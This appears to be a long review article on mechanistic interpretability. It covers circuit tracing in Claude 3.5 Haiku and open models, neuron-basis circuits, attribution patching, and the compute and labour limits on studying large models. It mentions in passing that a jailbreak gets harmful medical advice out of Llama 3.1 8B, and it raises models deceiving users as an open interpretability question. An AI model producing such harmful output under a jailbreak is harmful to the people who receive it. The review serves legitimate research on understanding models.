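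One problem is that a replacement model reproduces the original poorly. Without error nodes and freezing, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest dictionary for the research model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku is a more capable model, and its dictionary had a higher error, 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

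Error nodes stand for the part of the model's computation that the replacement model fails to reproduce, but researchers can't interpret them or trace anything back through them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell from the graph what had set off the refusal.

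Attention is a more basic gap. The method freezes attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where the right answer is "(B) 1945". The graph traces Haiku's answer back to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked B over the other letters. The same problem affects induction heads, which researchers had understood since 2021. For a prompt that repeats the name "Aunt Sally", the graph shows only that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. The Chinchilla study, by contrast, explained more about attention than about the MLP blocks.

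The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. The researchers therefore have to group features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

The researchers also tested whether the replacement computes its answers in the same way as the original, by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs are therefore more reliable for tracing the next few steps than a long chain.

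Each graph also covers only one prompt, such as the sentence about Dallas, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small covers a whole family of sentences about two people. The transcoder's weights could in principle give connections that hold for every prompt, but millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that does nothing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these "interference weights" and describe them as a central obstacle to a more general account. The group studied single prompts mainly to avoid them.

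The papers extended circuit analysis to a much more capable model partly by explaining only selected steps on selected prompts and taking the attention patterns as given. Even so, the Dallas example connects a chain of recognisable concepts from input to output in a commercial model, and no comparable result existed for a large model in 2023.

### Circuits in open models

Outside Anthropic, researchers began with much smaller models. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time. Goodfire then used it to study a task involving years, whose mechanism Hanna, Liu and Variengien had explained in 2023.

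The transcoder had features that promoted later years, as expected, but not all of them behaved like the neurons in the earlier study. One of the most influential promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year was, so it would support "62" even after "90". Another was active only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The comparison may therefore depend on many features that each contribute a little. The transcoder may also divide the computation differently from the model.

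In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released free software for the whole process and tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with around 1 billion parameters. Their transcoder had about 1 million features and took 17 hours to train on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They report a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features rather than from error nodes.

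Most open work on larger models uses ordinary transcoders, one per layer, which are simpler to train. The free library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs from them, and Google's Gemma 2 2B was one of the first models it supported. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They found that features combining what something looks like with what it means appear only in the higher layers. They ran their interventions in the replacement model, so their tests are weaker evidence about the original model than those on Haiku.

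Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers still have to use the transcoders to trace and test circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, April 2026) describes its study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as the largest of its kind on open models. Hanna and Ameisen tested only the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, because the transcoders they used covered models only up to 14 billion parameters.

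Researchers wanted to know whether the planning found in Claude Haiku's poems also occurs in open models, and at what size it begins. They set two conditions for calling something planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must also shape the words leading up to it. Predicting the later word with a probe isn't enough, since a probe could also predict the output of a model that always writes the same thing.

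The simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To produce "accountant", a model has to write "an" first, though "a" is far more common in English. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on sentences that require "an" rose with size in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

In the largest of these models, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models do worse on "an" sentences but hardly affected "a" sentences. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the mistakes, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features didn't help. So the mid-sized models seem to have a rudimentary form of the same mechanism, but it is often too weak to overcome the preference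 for "a".

The poetry results were less like Haiku's. The larger Qwen3 models completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme, and they often selected the rhyming word before reaching the end of the line. But Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that this word influenced the rest of the line, even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

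## Could circuits have been traced through a model's own neurons?

Hanna and Ameisen could trace circuits only in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, because the transcoders they used did not cover larger ones. But every model already has neurons. If researchers can build circuits directly from neurons, circuit analysis was slow to reach large models partly because they believed neurons were too muddled to use.

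Researchers at Stanford University and Transluce, an AI research organisation, challenged that belief in November 2025. The published version of their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that are about as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers changed where they measured the neurons and how they estimated each one's effect.

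### Measuring before the output matrix

In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP block has 14,336 neurons, and its final matrix turns their activations into 4,096 numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream. Earlier studies that compared neurons with autoencoder features had treated these 4,096 outputs as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the 14,336 activations before the final matrix.

Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and its column in the final matrix is (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, …). The block then adds (1, −0.6, 0.8, …) to the stream. That one neuron changes nearly all of the 4,096 output numbers, so a circuit made of output numbers needs a great many of them to represent its effect. The non-linear function also acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons. Nothing comparable favours alignment with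 individual dimensions of the output.

The test task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to rank the neurons, kept the top-ranked ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. On 40 new pairs they then measured

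faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

where m is the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and "none" is the model with every neuron set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the opposite test, averaging out only the circuit's neurons, which should bring the score down to 0 if the circuit leaves nothing important out.

Moving the measurement to the other side of the matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

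### Attribution with one backward pass

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, far too many to patch one at a time, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients instead. One backward pass through the model computes how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each neuron's activation.

A rate measured for small changes in a neuron's activation can be badly wrong for large ones. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the rate at several points between the neuron's activations on the two sentences. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which took ten backward passes, and they cite evidence that the results are noisy in deep models.

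They got better results from a method called RelP, which they and another group developed at the same time. It makes the model linear around one particular input, so that a single backward pass is enough. Attention patterns and normalisation factors stay fixed at their actual values, as in an attribution graph. The MLP blocks need more care because Llama's are "gated", meaning that each neuron multiplies two numbers:

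neuron = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Here x is the block's input, and g and u are vectors learned in training. RelP freezes the σ part, leaving a plain product. But gradients count a product twice. If the two factors are 3 and 4, the product is 12. The rate for the first factor is 4, which credits it with 3 × 4 = 12, and the same calculation credits the second with another 12. RelP halves both, so that the credits add up to 12 again. The score of a neuron is then

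score = (activation on this sentence − activation on the other) × gradient in the linear version

Arora and colleagues call the linear version a "replacement model", but it has no trained parts, unlike the replacement models built from transcoders. It gives the same output as the original model, and they use it only to calculate gradients. They run all the final tests on the original model, so there is no reconstruction error and no need for error nodes.

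With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests, closing the gap with autoencoder features. The method also worked when the researchers ranked neurons using single sentences instead of matched pairs. Additional tests on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because all the attention heads keep working while the other neurons are set to their averages. Arora and colleagues also needed many more connections than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. Like an attribution graph, RelP doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

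### Back to Dallas

To see whether such circuits make sense to people, Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example from the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Tracing identified 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions, and the 23 fell into six groups much like those in Haiku: Dallas, Texas, "capital", "state", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

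When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. For most of the questions, turning this neuron down or up could switch the top answer between the capital and the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

The agreement with Haiku is striking because the model and the kind of unit are both different. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram. The labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

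According to Arora and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues had compared their transcoder features with neurons only by keeping the most active neurons. Ameisen and colleagues didn't report running their gradient-based tracing on neurons. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the expensive training of transcoders had improved the circuits.

In April 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the reading of neuron circuits as well. Their system:

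1. traces a circuit of neurons for each prompt in a set;
2. calculates which words in the prompt drove each neuron, and which next tokens the neuron made more or less likely;
3. groups neurons whose causes and effects are similar;
4. has one language model propose descriptions of each group and another predict the group's behaviour from each description, then keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

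For the state capitals, ADAG's descriptions of what drives a group of neurons predicted the group's behaviour about as well as human descriptions did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. Its descriptions of how a group affects the output did better than the human ones, at 0.81 against 0.65. That comparison slightly favours ADAG, because it chooses its descriptions by the same score. ADAG also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that gets harmful medical advice out of Llama 3.1 8B.

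Most of these experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model, but the researchers repeated their analyses on Qwen3 32B, which Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders didn't cover.

### Do most neurons have one job?

A circuit can be small and faithful even if nobody can tell what its neurons mean. Evidence from 2023 suggested that most neurons were hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. A project at OpenAI the same year used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

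Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and had worked with Olah on the first circuits, now thinks researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits treat each neuron in a gated block as two "poles", one for strongly positive values and one for strongly negative values, each with its own meaning. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as the open model Kimi K3.

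Cammarata gives two reasons for the change since 2023. The first is that newer architectures, designed to help deep networks learn, also made their neurons easier to interpret. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. The second reason is better tools. One neuron in a language model responds to the Titanic but also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, but the tool missed this because it used only earlier text. In ADAG's experiments, too, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly inadequate for explaining why neurons outside the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B fired.

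Most of the remaining cases follow a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and later comes to detect related things as well. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the combination was arbitrary. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, even the famous neuron for cats and cars simply responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

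Bricken and colleagues' calculation that training can favour a neuron that responds to two unrelated tokens is still valid. The disagreement is about how common such neurons are in real networks, and a figure like 90% depends on what counts as one function and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough indication.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements, but on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it isn't a direct check of the 90%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest.

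They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations predicted from the description made up for 73% of the damage done by removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored. This applies to strong activations.
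- Text written to fit the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the least demanding. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would probably still score well on this test against random text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds the token "John", so its output shows a single function that its unrelated inputs obscure.

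Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a signal between layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A neuron's output is one fixed vector scaled by its activation, so it works much like a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

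### Readable neurons, but too many of them

Those who replied to Goodfire mostly accept that neurons are more useful than researchers had thought, but dispute how much this helps. The most concrete reply is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models. It treats the 2.9% rise in prediction error as a fixed limit and measures how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within it.

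In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises about twentyfold. The same happens, less steeply, in the other families of ordinary models:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
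| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues asked which neurons decide between "does" and "do", while these figures count the neurons that a model needs to predict text of any kind. A full explanation of a model's output would have to cover a number closer to 286,000, and nobody can follow that many neurons for every token, even with a good description of each.

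The study also shows that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% is a little low. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons are selected on the same terms, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens between experts. The study doesn't include that check for Goodfire's model, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the claim that 90% of poles have one main function.

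Other critics objected to the essay's tone more than to its data. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. In the view of Jacob Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, researchers understand under 0.01% of what goes on inside the strongest models, and the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

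Hilton's percentage is best read as "almost nothing", which is compatible with Cammarata's 90%. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how neurons combine when the model writes a proof or deceives a user. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The case for neurons also allows for superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater, but not in the neurons, because having it in both places would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers who want to read the residual stream may still need trained dictionaries.

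### Would it have worked in 2022 or 2023?

Most of the mathematics was already available. Integrated gradients dates from 2017, and Arora and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Ali and colleagues with an earlier version of the method for making a transformer linear around one input. The Chinchilla team still had 13 MLP blocks to explain in 2023 and could in principle have ranked the neurons inside them.

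A bigger uncertainty is whether neuron circuits would have worked on older models. All the neuron circuits described above come from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which date from 2024 or later. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP blocks let a model hold more features while keeping few neurons active at a time. Llama 2 has gated blocks, including in its 70-billion-parameter version, but GPT-2 and Pythia, on which researchers did much of the early circuit work, don't. If they are right, neuron circuits might have worked on the models probing researchers were using but failed on the ones circuit researchers were using.

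The poor scores of 2023 fit this account but don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model had no gated blocks either. They were already measuring activations before the output matrix, so measuring in the wrong place can't explain their neurons' poor scores. There was also some encouraging evidence in 2023, when Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons. With a limit of one, they found individual neurons that were highly relevant to a particular feature.

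Interpreting the neurons would have been harder than finding them. For the Texas circuit, Arora and colleagues relied on automatic descriptions that Transluce had published in October 2024, and ADAG and Goodfire used language models from 2025 and 2026. A team in 2023 would have had to read hundreds of neurons by hand or use the automatic methods of the time, which could explain almost none of them. It also wouldn't have had the Haiku study as a guide to which groups to look for.

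Researchers could therefore have saved some time by changing their minds about neurons sooner, but probably not the whole delay. Gated open models and usable descriptions of their neurons were both available by October 2024, only five months before Anthropic published its attribution graphs for Haiku. Researchers outside Anthropic could have saved more time, since they were still waiting for transcoders in 2026. Researchers can still run the current method on Llama 2 70B to test whether neuron circuits would have worked in 2023.

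## Was the obstacle computing power, labour or access to weights?

A team tracing neurons in 2023 still needed chips to run the experiments, people to interpret the results and a large model to study. Researchers have blamed a shortage of each for the slow progress of circuit analysis. The shortages eased at different times, so we can check whether researchers found circuits in larger models after each one eased.

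### What the experiments cost

Running a transformer takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, or 14 trillion for a text of 100 tokens. A probe needs one such run for each example. Fitting the probe takes almost no computation by comparison, because a probe on Llama 2 70B has only 8,192 weights.

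Activation patching needs a separate run for each part of the model. Patching every attention head and MLP block once takes 156 runs in GPT-2 small and 5,200 in Chinchilla. That is 33 times as many runs, and each takes about 600 times as much computation, so the total computation is about 20,000 times higher. Patching every pair of parts takes 12,090 runs in GPT-2 small and 13.5 million in Chinchilla, which makes the total about 670,000 times higher.

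But GPT-2 small is so cheap to run that even 20,000 times its cost is modest. The times below are for 100 examples of 100 tokens each, on one Nvidia H100 chip working at half its top speed, or about 500 trillion operations per second:

| Experiment | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations for a probe | 70 billion | 3 seconds |
| Patching every head and MLP block | GPT-2 small | 0.7 seconds |
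| Patching every head and MLP block | 70 billion | 4 hours |
| Patching every pair of them | 70 billion | 10,500 hours |

Real experiments take longer, since a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one chip and patching code rarely uses a chip's full capacity. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) left out one comparison because patching every connection in GPT-2 small took too much computing power, although by the calculation above, patching its roughly 32,000 connections should take less than two seconds per example.

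Still, a well-equipped laboratory could run the third experiment even if it took forty hours instead of four. Lieberum and colleagues needed much less than that for Chinchilla, because they patched only 45 of its parts one at a time.

Computing power becomes a serious obstacle when the parts being patched are smaller. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each of them for a single pair of prompts would take one H100 more than 24 years.

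### Estimating every patch at once

Neel Nanda worked on a way round this cost while at Anthropic and published it in 2023. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces the separate runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient

If an activation would rise from 2 to 5 and the gradient (the answer's sensitivity to a small change) is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. One run on each of the two prompts gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs, so the total is about four runs, however many parts the model has.

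Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that the faster method reduces this by a factor of about 30,000, to four runs. Four runs of a 70-billion-parameter model take only about 15 times as much compute as patching every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small with a separate run for each.

The estimate assumes that the answer changes in proportion to the change in activation. Nanda found this assumption reasonable for small components, such as a single head's output, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream, and recommended the method for exploring rather than confirming results. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated with measured effects in a small model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large.

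Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, were more worried about important parts that the method misses altogether. They found two common causes.

The straight-line estimate first fails when attention is already close to its limit. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, with 99.9% on "Mary", and patching lowers the attention score for "Mary" by 10. The true share falls to about 4%, but the estimate is 98.9%, because near 99.9% the share barely responds to small changes in the score. The researchers fixed this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the estimate only for the steps after it.

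The second cause is cancellation. A part might raise the right answer's score by 10 directly but lower it by 9 through its influence on later parts, for a true effect of 1. If the indirect reduction is estimated at 10 instead, the part seems to do nothing. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. In an 80-layer model, that takes about as much computation as 160 ordinary runs.

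In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, and the corrected version generally did better still. They advise researchers to patch the top-ranked parts properly afterwards to find any that the method has overrated. Researchers can then patch random groups of the remaining parts to estimate how large an effect they could have missed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a further correction to the method.

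Circuits in much larger models did not follow soon after 2023, as they should have if the main obstacle had been the computing power needed for patching. Some researchers did run out of computing power, though, including Tigges and colleagues at 2.8 billion parameters in 2024 and Pandey at 14 billion in 2026. Patching's computing requirements seem to have limited researchers with few chips much more than they limited the large laboratories.

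### The price of a replacement model

Training a replacement model takes far more computing power than patching. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take 210 hours on an H100, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours.

The cost rises steeply because each feature can write to every later layer. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so roughly

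operations ≈ 6 × tokens × features × width × (layers + 3) / 2

where the width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The last factor counts the one vector that each feature reads and the (layers + 1)/2 vectors that it writes on average. This formula comes within about 6% of both estimates. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, it gives about 17,000 hours for the same 5 million features and 3 billion training tokens. The transcoder would have 1.7 trillion parameters, 24 times as many as the model it was meant to explain. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic used up to six times as many features and about 16 billion tokens.

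A single sparse autoencoder takes less computation to train, but finding a circuit requires them at many layers. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models. They used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 took, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. They contrast these demands with the small amount of computing that probes and steering vectors require, and say that the demands limit what researchers outside industry can do.

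The second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, but includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, which have 270 million and 1 billion. Without special software, the computation and parameters that a cross-layer transcoder needs grow with the square of the number of layers in the model.

Some of the difficulty was engineering. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a forum summary of a discussion among the company's researchers, describes the mathematics of sparse autoencoders as relatively simple. Autoencoders for small models had fitted on a single chip, and the hard part was splitting a larger one across many chips. Anthropic solved this quickly, going from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet within eight months.

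Computing power and engineering help explain why open circuit work lagged behind Anthropic's after March 2025. They explain less about the years before 2023, when nobody was trying to train such replacements for large models. The amount of computing and engineering needed also depended on the method. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers can follow the rest of their procedure with ordinary transcoders, or even with the model's own neurons, which need no extra training.

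### Finding a circuit and explaining it

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) call reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models. They noticed that most circuit studies followed the same routine. Researchers chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided which parts to treat as units, patched those parts repeatedly until only the necessary connections remained, and then worked out what each remaining part did.

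Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the repeated patching:

1. Start at the output and take the connections into it one at a time.
2. Replace what a connection carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, and measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones.
3. If removing the connection makes less difference than a chosen threshold, leave it out permanently.
4. Move back to the earlier parts and repeat until reaching the input.

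On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on the task with "Mary" and "John", where it found the heads that lower the right answer's score only when the threshold was very small. Its results also changed a lot with the threshold, the corrupted prompts and the measure of performance.

Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to rank all the connections at once instead of testing them one by one. The estimates of individual effects were poor, but the ranking was much faster than ACDC and recovered three known circuits better overall, though ACDC did better on one of them. In a test on one task, running ACDC on the connections kept after the ranking improved the result further.

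By the end of 2023, researchers could find the wiring of a simple circuit in GPT-2 small almost automatically. This saved a lot of labour but didn't lead to comparable circuits in models hundreds of times larger. ACDC's diagrams show which heads and MLP blocks are connected, but not what any of them does. The Chinchilla team found its 45 parts easily but still faced months of work to understand some of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview, still describes manual circuit analysis as highly time-consuming.

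Automating the explanations took longer. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. They were worse than human descriptions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reported that the method worked less well on larger models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and that changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied.

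A year later, the method was more useful and very cheap. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short passages that activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. They then tested whether a model could use the description to pick out other passages that activated the feature. They put the cost of describing a million features at $200. A person spending five minutes on each feature would need about 42 working years.

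The descriptions still have gaps. Passages of 32 tokens are too short for features that depend on a longer context. Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the text that activates them. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern.

Newer systems test their descriptions of features and then revise them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that four rounds of revision cost $0.006 per feature with a small model, and estimates that they would cost less than $0.13 with the strongest models.

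The timing fits the idea that labour was the obstacle, since automatic descriptions became usable in 2024 and circuit analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed in March 2025. But Anthropic's researchers still labelled and grouped the features in their graphs by hand, so automatic descriptions can't fully explain the timing. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers built an interactive viewer to make it manageable.

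There were also very few people to do this work. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them in its own team. If one behaviour occupies several of those people for months, the field can't study many behaviours. Probing needs far fewer people. Two people, Gurnee and Tegmark, probed all three sizes of Llama 2.

### Weights, memory and tools

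To probe a model, researchers have to record its activations, which they can't do through an ordinary chatbot or a commercial interface. The release of Llama 2 in July 2023 gave them a capable 70-billion-parameter model to download, and probing papers followed almost at once. A larger open model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, had been available since July 2022, but it was much less capable.

Access to weights doesn't explain why circuit analysis reached large language models later than probes, because anyone with the weights can use both methods. A researcher who can add a steering vector to Llama 2 70B can also replace an attention head's output and run the backward passes that attribution patching needs.

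However, weights are only useful to people who can run them. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, GPT-2 small takes about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory and fits on a laptop. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 needs 26 gigabytes, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while the 70-billion-parameter version needs 140 gigabytes and therefore at least two chips. This is another plausible reason the main steering experiments of 2023 stopped at 13 billion parameters. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte, spread over several machines.

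Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed the models used in 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. More capable open models were available by then, so they suspect that engineering difficulties were partly responsible. That is plausible, but the survey covers interpretability research in general, so it can't show that these difficulties held back circuit analysis more than probing. Many researchers also choose small models because their question doesn't require a large one.

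The same team built NNsight and NDIF to try to remove those difficulties. With NNsight, a researcher describes an experiment in ordinary code, such as setting three neurons in a layer to 10. NDIF runs it on a shared server that already has the model loaded, then returns the results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the system to handle models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, and it supports gradients as well as patching. Researchers without suitable chips can therefore run the experiments behind either family of methods.

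Circuit analysis still lags behind probes and steering vectors, even with this barrier removed. Nearly two years after the NNsight paper, Hanna and Ameisen could trace circuits only in models of up to 14 billion parameters, because they lacked transcoders for larger ones. A remote server doesn't provide transcoders unless somebody has already trained them.

The large laboratories are the clearest test of whether access to weights was the obstacle, because they never had to wait for them. DeepMind had Chinchilla from 2022. Anthropic had its own large models, plenty of chips and, through Nanda's project, an early version of attribution patching. But the circuits Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022 came from tiny transformers, apart from the evidence on induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

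### How much each obstacle explains

Access to weights explains when outsiders could begin working on large models, but very little of why probes and steering vectors reached those models before circuit analysis. Lack of access mattered most before July 2023, and during that period it held back probes as well as circuit analysis.

Computing power explains more of the delay, but mainly for circuit tracing that uses transcoders. In 2023 a laboratory could already patch every head in a 70-billion-parameter model, and attribution patching greatly reduced the computation required. Training transcoders still took so much computing power in 2026 that it limited which open models researchers could study.

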